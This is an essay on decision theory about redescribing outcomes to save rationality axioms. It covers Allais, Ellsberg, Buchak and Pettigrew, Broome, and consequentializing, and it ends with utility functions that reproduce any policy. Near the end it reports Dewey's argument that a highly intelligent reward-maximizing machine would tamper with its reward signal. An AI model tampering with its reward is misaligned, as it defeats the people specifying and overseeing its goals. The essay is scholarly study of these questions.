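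One redescription includes in each outcome the slices that the guest leaves for others. The shorter menu then contains "the small slice, leaving the medium one", and the longer menu contains "the small slice, leaving the medium and the large ones". No outcome appears on both menus, so the guest's choices from them cannot violate the contraction property.

Another redescription identifies each slice by its size rank on the menu. The shorter menu then contains the largest and second-largest slices, and the longer menu contains those two and the smallest. The property does not hold vacuously here, although Baccelli and Mongin say it does. The shorter menu is now part of the longer one, so a guest who takes the second-largest slice from three must also take the second-largest from two, as Sen's guest does. The property now forbids taking the medium slice from both menus, which it used to allow,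 because that slice is the second-largest on one menu and the largest on the other. Redescription therefore need not make an axiom empty. If some outcomes on different menus still count as the same, the axiom may instead forbid a different set of choices.

### The Allais paradox

In 1953 the French economist Allais proposed the best-known counterexample to expected utility. An agent chooses between lotteries A and B, and then between C and D. The prizes are in millions of francs.

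| Lottery | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 100% | none |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | none | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | none | 90% |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A and D. A makes the agent rich for certain, and a prudent person might not give that up for even a 1% risk of getting nothing. With either C or D, the agent will probably get nothing, so it may as well try for the bigger prize. Allais also gave a subtler reason. Choosing B over A raises the chance of getting nothing by one percentage point, and so does choosing D over C, but the increase matters more when there was no such chance before than when the chance was already 89%.

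No utility function on the three prizes recommends both choices. Preferring A to B requires:

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides gives:

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Adding 0.89u(0) to both sides gives:

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0)

The left-hand side is now the expected utility of C, and the right-hand side is that of D. Since each step can be reversed, an agent who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B if and only if it prefers C to D. It may choose A and C or B and D, but not A and D or B and C.

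Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom rules out the same pairs. Let L be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of 0. A can be written as an 11% chance of 100 and an 89% chance of 100, and B as an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100. Replacing 100 with 0 in the 89% part turns A into C and B into D. Independence requires the agent to ignore the part that both options in a choice share, so both choices depend on whether it prefers 100 to L.

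To save the axiom, we can split off a new outcome, "0 when 100 was certain", which only B can produce. Let u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.2, and let the new outcome have a utility of −2. The expected utilities are then:

A: 1

B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99

C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

Allais's choices now maximize expected utility, and with these utilities for the prizes, they would do so for any value of the new outcome below −1. If 500 were worth 2, the new outcome would have to be worth less than −9, so an agent that greatly valued the extra money would also have to hate missing out on a certain fortune.

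If the new outcome may have any value, splitting it off is enough to fit all four pairs of choices. For example, an agent for whom 500 is worth 1.05 and the new outcome is worth 1 would choose B and C. But this agent would rather get nothing after turning down a certain fortune than get nothing in any other way. Suppose we require the new outcome to be no better than an ordinary 0. Preferring C to D means that 500 is worth less than 1.1, so the expected utility of B is less than 0.11 + 0.89 = 1 and the agent must choose A. The pair B and C is then impossible again, so with one split and one modest assumption about regret, the theory excludes one pair of choices instead of two.

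Tagging every outcome with its lottery removes even that. The four lotteries have eight possible results between them, such as "100 from B" and "0 from D". We can assign 1 to every result of the lotteries the agent chooses and 0 to every result of those it rejects. Each chosen lottery then has an expected utility of 1 and each rejected lottery 0, so all four pairs of choices fit. They still fit if we require more money to be better within each lottery, because we can start with utilities that increase with money and add a large enough bonus to every result of each chosen lottery.

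### Three complaints about redescription

The usual reason for splitting the zero is regret. Suppose an urn contains 100 numbered balls, and the ball drawn determines the prize.

| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses B and draws ball 11 will probably regret not having taken A. If it chooses D and draws ball 11, it may feel less regret, because most of the other balls would also have paid nothing. The finer description therefore gives B the outcome "0 with regret" on ball 11 and D the outcome "0 without regret". Baccelli and Mongin point out that the urn version also tests a different axiom. Independence applies to lotteries, which contain no states of the world, so the table instead tests Savage's Sure-Thing Principle, which is weaker. Saving the Sure-Thing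 Principle would not save Independence, but philosophers generally treat the two as one, and Baccelli and Mongin do the same for the sake of argument.

Baccelli and Mongin think the worry about emptiness understates the problem, and they add three complaints, one of which they call logical triviality. Once the outcomes are split, the Sure-Thing Principle no longer conflicts with Allais's choices, but only because it no longer applies to them. A successful defence would show that the principle requires an agent who prefers A to B to prefer D to C. Baccelli and Mongin compare redescription to dismissing a failed experiment by saying the conditions weren't right, which discards the result without explaining it.

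The regret story is also incomplete. An agent who chooses A and draws one of balls 1–10 has missed out on 500 and should regret that too, but the redescription omits this regret. Once we include all the regrets, the agent's choice depends on how they balance.

The most serious complaint, theoretical insularity, is that those who redescribe outcomes seldom use the precise theories economists have of regret, disappointment and choices that depend on the menu. Baccelli and Mongin therefore propose a test they call theoretical expansion, which develops the redescription with the best available theory of the feeling or rule it mentions, then checks whether the choices follow and the axiom still holds.

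Sen's examples pass imperfectly. For the cake, Baccelli and Mongin use a theory by Bossert and Suzumura in which a norm forbids some options on each menu. Politeness forbids the medium slice when the only other slice is small. An amended contraction property applies only to permitted options, so the guest satisfies it trivially when the shorter menu leaves the medium slice forbidden. This result depends on describing the slices by size. If we describe them by rank, as above, the original property requires the guest's choice.

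Sen's other example is about information. A woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert treats "going for tea" as a set of two possible outcomes, tea in a house without cocaine and tea in a house with it. She prefers this set to staying at home, but prefers staying at home to tea in a house she knows has cocaine. A single ranking of sets explains both choices. The contraction property still holds only trivially, because the offer of cocaine changes the possible outcomes of going for tea.

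Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails in Allais's case. They try the minimax-regret rule, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 1.2, choosing A can cause a regret of at most 0.2 (on balls 1–10), while choosing B can cause a regret of 1 (on ball 11), so the agent chooses A. But C and D produce the same regrets as A and B respectively, so the agent also chooses C. On ball 11, for example, an agent who chose D misses the 100 from C, just as one who chose B misses the 100 from A. Subtler regret theories also compare the options ball by ball and give the same result. Loomes and Sugden's theory yields Allais's choices only on the special assumption that separate, independent draws settle the lotteries.

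Disappointment depends on how a prize compares with what the same lottery might have paid. Getting nothing is more disappointing from B than from D, because B pays 139 on average and D pays only 50. An agent who compares the lotteries by their worst results chooses C over D, because the worst result of both is 0 and it is less disappointing from C, which pays only 11 on average. Baccelli and Mongin use the same rule but mistakenly conclude that the agent chooses A and D.

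Averaging the results works better. Suppose disappointment lowers the value of any prize below the lottery's average by 0.1. Then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.12 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.92. C is worth 0.11 − 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.021 and D is worth 0.12 − 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.03. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C, as in Allais's example.

However, if outcomes are sums of money, this agent violates the Sure-Thing Principle, because changing the prize on balls 12–100 changes how disappointing ball 11 is. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that regret theory satisfies the principle but can't account for Allais's choices, while disappointment theory accounts for the choices but violates the principle. But if "0, having expected 139" and "0, having expected 50" are different outcomes, the agent in my calculation maximizes expected utility over them, and the principle holds trivially, as in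 Sen's cases.

Ellsberg's paradox comes closest to passing the test. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. Ellsberg would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that red is more likely than black, but the second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins both bets in the second pair.

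The redescription gives each ball a number. Ball 1 is red and balls 2 and 3 can each be black or yellow, so the urn has four possible compositions. In second-order expected utility theory, the agent works out a bet's expected utility for each composition, applies a curved function to each result, and averages the transformed values. Suppose all four compositions are equally likely, each ball has the same chance of being drawn, winning is worth 1, and the function is the square root. The bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the composition, so it scores 0.577. The bet on black has a chance of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 or 0, depending on the composition, and scores 0.493. "Black or yellow" scores 0.816 and "red or yellow" scores 0.803, so the agent makes Ellsberg's choices.

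Baccelli and Mongin approve of this result because the theory is fully worked out and the choices can be deduced from it. But the redescription changes the states and leaves the outcomes as sums of money. The Sure-Thing Principle also holds only within each of the two levels of uncertainty, and Ellsberg's choices still violate it when the levels are combined. So the most successful of the three redescriptions explains the choices by modifying expected utility theory, even though redescription was supposed to make modifying it unnecessary.

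### Buchak's dilemma and Pettigrew's reply

Lara Buchak would also modify the theory. In risk-weighted expected utility, an agent has a risk function r as well as probabilities and utilities. The agent values an act by starting with the utility of its worst result and adding each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², the agent gives extra weight to bad results. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, A is worth 1, B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. This agent makes Allais's choices, A over B and D over C, without any split outcomes.

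A defender of expected utility might still redescribe the agent's outcomes. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* restates a dilemma for this move. If we may split outcomes as finely as we like and assign them any utilities, we can attribute any probabilities to the agent. But if we restrict the outcomes or utilities enough to prevent this, we can no longer assign utilities that consistently capture the agent's preferences.

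Richard Pettigrew, who defends redescription, explains the first half of the dilemma in *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. Suppose we tag every outcome with the act that produced it. We can then give each act a number, with higher numbers for preferred acts, and choose any probabilities. The utilities of each act's outcomes only have to average to that act's number, for instance because they all equal it. An agent's choices will then fit a 10% chance of rain as well as a 90% chance. We also can't infer anything about the agent's other choices from them, because no outcome belongs to more than one act.

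The other half of the dilemma arises when we try to choose the utilities less freely. Suppose an act has results worth 3, 5 and 6, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14, while its ordinary expected utility is 4.8. We can get 4.14 as an expected utility by multiplying each result's utility by a factor that depends on its rank. The factors are 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4, which make the results worth 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, with a probability-weighted average of 4.14.

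Buchak objected that this fails when results are tied, because nothing about the act determines how to order them. Suppose the result worth 5 is really two results, X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.1. If we rank X below Y, the factor for X is (0.7² − 0.5²) / 0.2 = 1.2, so X is worth 6. If we rank Y below X, the factor for X is (0.6² − 0.4²) / 0.2 = 1, so X is worth 5.

Pettigrew solves this by treating tied results as a group, so both X and Y have a factor of 1.1 and a utility of 5.5. He then shows that any agent who satisfies Buchak's axioms maximizes expected utility over outcomes tagged with their acts. The utility of each tagged outcome must equal the utility of getting the same result for certain, multiplied by the appropriate factor. This restriction makes the agent's probabilities unique, so the redescription avoids both halves of the dilemma.

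Buchak also objected that utilities should apply to ends, whereas an outcome that includes the act leading to it is partly a means. Pettigrew replies that an agent who chooses safely gets "£50 from the safe choice", not just £50. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, who thought an agent could reasonably consider a death worse if the agent caused it. We can start with how bad the death is when someone else causes it, then adjust for the agent's part in it. In the same way, Pettigrew starts with the utility of a guaranteed £50 and adjusts for the risk the agent took to get it.

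Buchak concedes that Pettigrew's utilities are consistent and don't permit arbitrary probabilities, but denies that they describe anything the agent cares about. In the example, the best result has the lowest utility, 2.4. Subtracting a constant from all the original utilities changes the order of the tagged outcomes, even though the agent's preferences between acts stay the same.

| Original utilities (worst, middle, best) | Utilities when tagged | Tagged outcomes from highest to lowest |
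|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 2.4 | Middle, worst, best |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 1.2 | Middle, best, worst |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0.4 | Best, middle, worst |

If there is a fact about which of these outcomes the agent prefers, Pettigrew's utilities can't represent it. Buchak thinks they conflate how much the agent values a result with how much it minds risk. The utilities are less constrained than in Bolker's theorem, where the different pairs of probabilities and desirabilities that fit an agent's preferences at least rank every proposition in the same order.

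This objection concerns what the utilities mean, and it doesn't show that Pettigrew's theory excludes too little. Dividing the tagged utilities by their factors recovers Buchak's formula, so the two theories permit the same preferences between acts. With r(p) = p², for example, neither allows someone to prefer both B to A and C to D, because the first preference requires a utility above 2.99 for 500 and the second requires one below 1.21. Tagging outcomes with their lotteries allowed every pair of choices when the utilities were unrestricted, but Pettigrew's rule excludes this pair by tying each tagged utility to the value of receiving a prize for certain.

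## Rules for telling outcomes apart, and the case for having none

Pettigrew lets outcomes be distinguished as finely as anyone likes but restricts the utilities they can have. Broome instead restricts the outcomes, counting two as distinct exactly when some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. Johan Gustafsson gave a similar rule in 2022, under which x and y are the same outcome if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting x for certain and getting y for certain.

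### Differences that justify a preference

Broome calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice is a justifier, so Maurice may treat staying at home after refusing the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. Herb, the investor, wants only a high return, and a Fiat share pays the same whichever share he turned down. "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are therefore one outcome, and his cyclic preferences violate Transitivity.

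Broome's other remedy was to require indifference between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. Filipović notes that Broome regards this as essentially the same condition as the first. Herb's choices fit a ranking only if he ranks Fiat higher when the alternative is Renault than when it is Volkswagen, but this version of the rule requires him to be indifferent between those two outcomes.

How much Transitivity excludes now depends on what the choices are about. Herb's three shares remain three outcomes, so six of the eight possible patterns of choice fit a utility function. Splitting "home" in two means that Maurice's three choices connect four outcomes in a line: home after refusing Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home after refusing mountaineering. A line contains no loop, so all eight patterns fit. If we add that cowardice can only make an outcome worse, seven fit, because the cycle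 opposite to Maurice's would require him to prefer staying home as a coward to staying home without cowardice. The axiom is the same for shares and holidays, so the difference comes entirely from claims about what people have reason to care about.

Broome thinks a moderate Humean can't adopt the rule because it forbids Herb from preferring Fiat in one setting to Fiat in the other, whatever else he prefers.

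To apply the rule, we also need a way to recognize justifiers. For Broome, a fact is a justifier if it makes the outcome better or worse. Filipović tests this with a version of the example in which Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Feeling silly is a justifier if it changes the value of staying at home. But we can't know whether it does until we know whether Maurice can rationally treat the two ways of staying at home as different, which the rule was supposed to determine. And if feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen doesn't. Filipović would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as Transitivity hold in some domains and not in others.

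James Dreier tried to limit splitting without judging any preference by an outside standard. He would ask whether Maurice prefers "home after refusing Rome" to mountaineering. Nobody can offer Maurice this choice, but he may still have an opinion about it, and if he prefers home, his cycle is rational. Mamou objects with the example of Mauricette, who has the same cycle because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She loves skiing and would choose the mountains over home in any setting, so she fails Dreier's test, although her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. Dreier could ask about every comparison of this kind, but five options give twenty labelled outcomes and 190 pairs of them, and an agent can face only ten of those pairs as choices. Any violation of Transitivity would have to involve some of the other 180, so an observer could find it only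 by asking the agent.

### Schwarz's case for no restriction

Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks the dispute over whether to restrict outcomes is largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they define utility on material goods and get a theory that predicts what consumers will do. Philosophers want a general account of how to promote one's goals given one's information, whatever the goals are. Schwarz grants that any behaviour fits the philosophers' theory, and thinks it should, because for any behaviour we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and the behaviour is a good means to that goal.

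Schwarz's argument against Broome and Gustafsson concerns an agent with an irrational desire. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but the agent prefers x, chooses it whenever she can, and would pay a dollar to exchange y for it. Under Broome's rule, x and y have the same utility, so by paying she would give up a dollar for nothing and fail to maximize expected utility. Schwarz replies that she wouldn't be acting against her desires and that, given how much she wants x, she ought to pay. He would say that x has the higher utility for her, and that Broome's rule wrongly faults her choice when the fault is in her desire.

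Schwarz also denies that unrestricted splitting is ad hoc. Any systematic theory must define outcomes, and his could treat them as complete possible worlds or, following David Lewis, as propositions that specify only how good things are by the agent's standards. Either choice guarantees that an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, whereas treating outcomes as sums of money does not. To predict consumers' behavior, he would keep the expected utility formula and restrict the utility function, as Pettigrew did with Buchak's theory.

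A drawback of Schwarz's view is that we can criticize someone's choices only if we can learn what they want from something other than their choices, such as what they tell us. Herb's cycle is a mistake if he cares only about returns, but not if he also hates certain purchases. He buys the same shares in both cases, so a utility function constructed from his choices will never show that he has made a mistake. Tversky complained that a theory with unrestricted consequences can't be used to predict or criticize choices. Schwarz accepts the point about prediction, but he can resist the point about criticism only if we have this other evidence of people's goals.

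Mamou defends moderate Humeanism similarly. He argues that every description of a decision problem rests on an unstated assumption that it includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, the outcomes are sums of money because we assume the agent doesn't enjoy one colour for its own sake. Maurice's preferences are intransitive if his list of outcomes has three members and transitive if it has four, but he can't claim that both lists are right. Decision theory tests his preferences over a given list but doesn't determine which list to use. On this reading, Broome made a category mistake, because moderate Humeanism concerns preferences over a given list and so neither permits nor forbids splitting outcomes.

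Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects about a disease that would kill 600 people unless someone acted. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a 1/3 chance of saving everyone, but preferred a 1/3 chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. These preferences are inconsistent only if "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome, and a theory of consistency can't determine whether they do.

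In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the same however we divide it into cases, but we still have to decide which proposition describes an agent's option. Suppose Maurice has the earlier utilities of 4 for home after refusing Rome, 3 for Rome, 2 for mountaineering and 1 for home after refusing mountaineering. If he thinks the two kinds of staying at home equally likely, "I stay at home" has a desirability of 2.5. That would have him choose Rome over home and home over mountaineering, the reverse of what he does. But when someone offers him the mountains, he knows that staying at home would be cowardly, so he compares mountaineering with 1 rather than 2.5.

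Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to determine which descriptions are admissible, and concedes that an argument against Humeanism might succeed within that theory. This postpones the difficulty, because the theory must either allow descriptions that include whatever Herb says he cares about, which makes his cycle harmless, or rule some of them out despite what he says, as Broome would.

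### What might have happened as part of the outcome

Labels such as "with regret" and "fair" don't explain what about a lottery makes its outcomes regrettable or fair. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) try to explain this in *Counterfactual Desirability* by extending Jeffrey's theory to propositions about what would have happened.

The construction begins with ordinary possible worlds and some suppositions, such as "the coin lands tails". An elementary possibility is a list containing the actual world and, for each supposition, the world that would be the case if the supposition were true. A proposition is any set of these lists, so "If the coin had landed tails, Ann would have got the kidney" is a proposition like any other. These propositions form a Boolean algebra. Bolker's theorem therefore applies directly to conditionals, which lay outside the algebra in Bradley's earlier theory, and the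 preferences only have to satisfy averaging, Impartiality and Bolker's other conditions.

In an example by the economist Peter Diamond, a hospital has one kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney directly to either of them. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", no utilities allow this, because the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, and an average can't exceed both. Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. We can distinguish the case in which Ann would have got it on tails from the case in which Bob would have got it either way. If an outcome is worth 10 when the other patient had a chance and 8 when the other patient had none, the toss is worth 10 and each direct gift is worth 8.

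The same method accommodates Allais's choices. Winning nothing after a risky choice is worse if the other choice would have guaranteed a prize. Broome has to add regret to the outcomes in one example and fairness in the other, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson use counterfactuals in both. They also claim an advantage over Buchak, whose formula never values a gamble above its best prize and so can't favour the coin toss.

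They deny that this trivializes decision theory, because they extend the domain in a principled way and Bolker's axioms still apply to every proposition in it. For example, the desirability of "heads, and Bob gets the kidney" must lie between the desirabilities of its two versions, the one in which Ann had a chance and the one in which she didn't. But the axioms don't limit how someone ranks the coin toss and the two direct gifts. Expected utility over who gets the kidney permits only two of the six strict rankings, those with the toss in the middle, while the theory with counterfactuals permits all six, even the two in which the toss comes last. Because the three policies are incompatible, an observer who sees only which one the agent picks cannot test the axioms, as is also true of Jeffrey's original theory.

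Bradley and Stefánsson also work out what we must add to recover standard expected utility, in which the value of an act is the sum, over the suppositions, of each supposition's probability times the desirability of the act's consequence under it. They assume centring, the condition that if a supposition is true, the world that would be the case under it is the actual world. Given centring, a desirability function is an expected utility if and only if two further conditions hold.

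Prospect actualism is the condition that, given what is actually the case, an agent's desires don't depend on what would have been the case under a supposition incompatible with the facts. Under this condition, a diner who had a terrible meal must think the situation no worse if the restaurant across the road would have served a good one. Fact–counterfact independence is a condition on beliefs, requiring an agent to treat what actually happens as probabilistically independent of what would have happened under a supposition incompatible with it.

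They reject this condition on beliefs with an example. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and someone opens the left one. The probability that the left box is empty is 1/2, and so is the probability that the right box would have contained the prize. If these were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4, but it is 1/2, because the prize is in the right box if the left is empty. If rationality required expected utility maximization in their sense, this obvious inference would be irrational.

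An equivalent set of conditions includes separability, under which the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails. Decision theorists often defended separability by saying that only what actually happens matters, but Bradley and Stefánsson show that neither idea implies the other. Even after the coin lands heads, someone might be glad that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, and be equally glad about that whoever gets it on heads. This also limits Broome's method. Even if we put regret into the description of the actual world until nothing counterfactual matters, the agent's beliefs about the boxes will still fail the independence condition.

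A defender of Savage can reply that the suppositions in the example are acts, opening the left box or the right, whereas Savage sums over states. If the states are "the prize is on the left" and "the prize is on the right", he can evaluate both acts without multiplying the probabilities of any counterfactuals. Bradley and Stefánsson apply the formula to every way of dividing up the possibilities, which Savage did not require. They answer that restricting it to maximally specific outcomes only narrows the scope of their results. Their case against expected utility is therefore weaker against someone who insists on Savage's careful choice of states, although that person must still explain the Allais and Diamond examples.

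### Outcomes derived from preferences over programs

In the theories so far, someone has to choose the outcomes before anyone can test the axioms. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2021) reverses this order and starts without a list of states or outcomes. The agent's options are short programs, such as "if the forecast says rain, take the umbrella, else leave it". Each program combines primitive choices ("take the umbrella") with tests, which are statements that may be true or false ("the forecast says rain"). The agent also has a theory, which is a set of statements it regards as certain.

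Suppose an agent can compare any two programs. By the theorem, some set of states, some set of outcomes, a probability function and a utility function together represent the agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy an axiom called cancellation. If some programs are incomparable, the preferences must satisfy a stronger form of the axiom, and representing them sometimes takes several probability or utility functions.

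The axiom compares two lists of programs of equal length. Suppose that, whatever the answers to the tests, both lists lead to the same primitive choices the same number of times. Then the agent can't like every program in one list at least as much as its counterpart in the other, and like one of them more. Take four programs for a walker:

| Program | If the forecast says rain | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
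| Always take | Take | Take |
| Always leave | Leave | Leave |
| Follow the forecast | Take | Leave |
| Defy the forecast | Leave | Take |

"Always take" and "always leave" together contain one "take" and one "leave" in each column, as do "follow" and "defy". Under cancellation, a walker who prefers always taking the umbrella to following the forecast therefore can't prefer always leaving it to defying the forecast. Both comparisons depend only on whether the walker wants an umbrella when the forecast is dry. Of the 24 strict rankings of these four programs, 8 satisfy cancellation.

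Even if we can choose any outcomes, we still can't represent the preferences that led others to split outcomes. Cancellation implies Transitivity, so Maurice's cyclic preferences have no representation if "stay at home" is a primitive choice. Allais's preferences have none either if we write the lotteries as programs that test which ball is drawn from the urn, with the three prizes as primitive choices. Together, A and D give one 100 and one 500 on each of balls 1–10, and one 100 and one 0 on every other ball. B and C together give the same, so by Cancellation an agent who prefers A to B can't prefer D to C. In the derived representation, "receive nothing" leads to the same outcome on ball 11 in every program, so B's zero on that ball can't be a different outcome from D's.

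The wording of the programs thus determines which outcomes count as the same, and describing one outcome in two ways can leave the agent free to value the descriptions differently. Blume and colleagues discuss an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982) on treatments for lung cancer, in which subjects saw equivalent figures framed as survival or as death. When subjects learned how many patients in a hundred survive each treatment, 18% preferred radiation to surgery. When they learned how many die, 44% did. An agent whose theory doesn't include "90 live if and only if 10 die" can switch in this way and still satisfy cancellation. If the theory includes all such equivalences, the agent must be indifferent between programs that differ only in equivalent wording, and switching violates cancellation.

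The same freedom lets an agent have Allais's preferences without violating cancellation. Allais offered A as a certain 100 million, not as a program with three branches that all pay the same. If "100 million for certain" is a primitive choice, and the agent's theory doesn't connect it to the three-branch program, cancellation no longer links A to C. Experimenters still know which words they used, so they can test the axiom without guessing what the subject takes the outcomes to be.

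Even so, Blume and colleagues warn that expected utility doesn't come "for free". In their proof, they first find a representation in which the value of a primitive choice varies with the state, then turn it into expected utility by changing the outcomes. We can infer little about beliefs from the result. Suppose that taking the umbrella on a rainy forecast adds 3 to a program's value, leaving it on a dry forecast adds 1, and the other combinations add nothing. These values fit both a 50% chance of a rainy forecast with utilities of 6 and 2 and a 10% chance with utilities of 30 and about 1.1. Blume and colleagues conclude that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside the theory justifies the outcomes. When the outcomes are given, as with money, their theorem requires more axioms, including one that stops the ranking of outcomes from varying with the answers to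 the tests.

### Moral theories restated as maximizing value

Moral philosophers have had the same argument about goodness. Consequentialism says that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best. To consequentialize another moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism agree with the theory about which acts are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory that people should obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. If we rank any outcome in which the agent obeys them above any in which the agent doesn't, consequentialism also implies that murder and lying are wrong, without mentioning God's will.

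Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* argues that this works for every plausible theory. We take whatever is relevant to the rightness of acts under the theory and make it relevant to the ranking of outcomes. The forum post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* states the idea in terms of utility and credits Martin Peterson with a limited proof.

Some theories need a different ranking of outcomes for each person. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, yet two broken promises are surely worse than one. Consequentializers reply that Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he can rank breaking one himself as worse than Bert and Carl breaking two, while a bystander ranks the two broken promises as worse.

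If every moral theory counts as consequentialist, consequentialism seems to amount only to the claim that right acts are right. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories don't count, even on a definition that makes this as easy as possible. On that definition, outcomes are whole possible worlds and "the good" means whatever we ought to maximize, even if that isn't its everyday meaning. Brown compares the term to "phlogiston", chemists' former name for whatever burning bodies release. Chemists could still refute the phlogiston theory by showing that burning releases nothing of the sort, and a moral theory refutes consequentialism if no ranking of worlds matches its verdicts. Brown breaks consequentialism into three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance) and argues that some familiar moral theories violate each.

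Agent neutrality requires the same ranking of worlds for everyone. Egoism violates it if two people can each choose between the same two worlds, and one world is better for the first person while the other is better for the second. A theory with moral dilemmas says that in some situations every available act is wrong. But if there are finitely many options and we can compare any two worlds, at least one option is at least as good as every other, and consequentialism permits it.

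A single ranking must also work for every set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory, self/other utilitarianism, on which an act is wrong only if some alternative is better both overall and for everyone except the agent. Suppose your last aspirin would relieve 10 units of your own pain or 2 units of a stranger's. Taking it is better overall and giving it away is better for others, so you may do either. Now suppose you could also take it and make the stranger a cup of tea worth 1 unit. This is better than merely taking the aspirin, both overall (11 to 10) and for others (1 to 0), but giving the aspirin away is still better for others. No single utility function on these three outcomes matches the theory's verdicts, because giving the aspirin away would have to tie with each of the other two options, which don't tie with each other. The encyclopedia counts the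 theory as consequentialist because it allows two rankings.

Philosophers still disagree about Brown's conclusion. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Peterson and Portmore among those who think we can consequentialize any plausible theory, so they can call Brown's counterexamples implausible. But *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics resist consequentializing.

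Whether a single ranking can reproduce both egoism and the verdicts about the aspirin depends on whether the same world can be available to different people or in different choices. If the description of a world includes who chose it and what else they could have done, each world belongs to one choice by one person. We can then assign 1 to every world that results from a right act and 0 to every other, and this ranking reproduces both sets of verdicts. Moral dilemmas still don't fit, because if every option in a finite set is wrong, they all get 0 and tie for best, so consequentialism permits them all.

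## Utility functions compared with programs that output actions

A utility function can reproduce most moral theories by assigning 1 to whatever results from a right act. It can reproduce an agent's behaviour in a similar but even simpler way, because a history already records everything the agent did. But a programmer can describe an agent without mentioning utility, by writing a program that takes in observations and returns actions. If we can restate every such program as a utility function, the restatement may add nothing to the program.

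### The action-matching utility function

A policy is deterministic if it gives exactly one action after each history. For a deterministic policy π, the action-matching utility function is:

U(h) = 1 if every action in the complete history h is the one that π gives at that point

U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π always takes the prescribed action, so every history it can produce has a utility of 1. Its expected utility is therefore 1, whatever the probabilities of the observations. No history has a utility above 1, so π maximizes expected utility. An agent that has some chance of departing from π has the same chance of producing a history with a utility of 0, so its expected utility is lower.

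Ties remain only between policies that differ in situations the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an example with two states, where an agent that takes a certain action in the first never reaches the second. Two policies that both take this action but differ in the second state produce the same histories, so no utility function on histories can rank one above the other.

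Daniel Dewey (2011) gave this proof in a draft of *Learning What to Value*, which Tim Tyler (2011) shared with an online discussion group that April. Dewey argued that a very intelligent machine built to maximize a reward signal would tamper with the signal. He would have liked to find an equally characteristic behaviour in machines that maximize a utility function on histories, but the proof shows that none exists, because every possible agent behaves like such a machine.

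The same fact helps people who want to specify an agent's behaviour, even though predicting behaviour requires a class of utility functions that can't express everything. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose learning a reward function from people's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. This can work only if some reward function leads to the behaviour people want. To argue that one exists, they start with H, the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If histories in H earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the best policy is the one most likely to stay in H. The agent must also be able to stay in H whatever it observes, since no policy could guarantee, for example, a history in which a coin lands heads.

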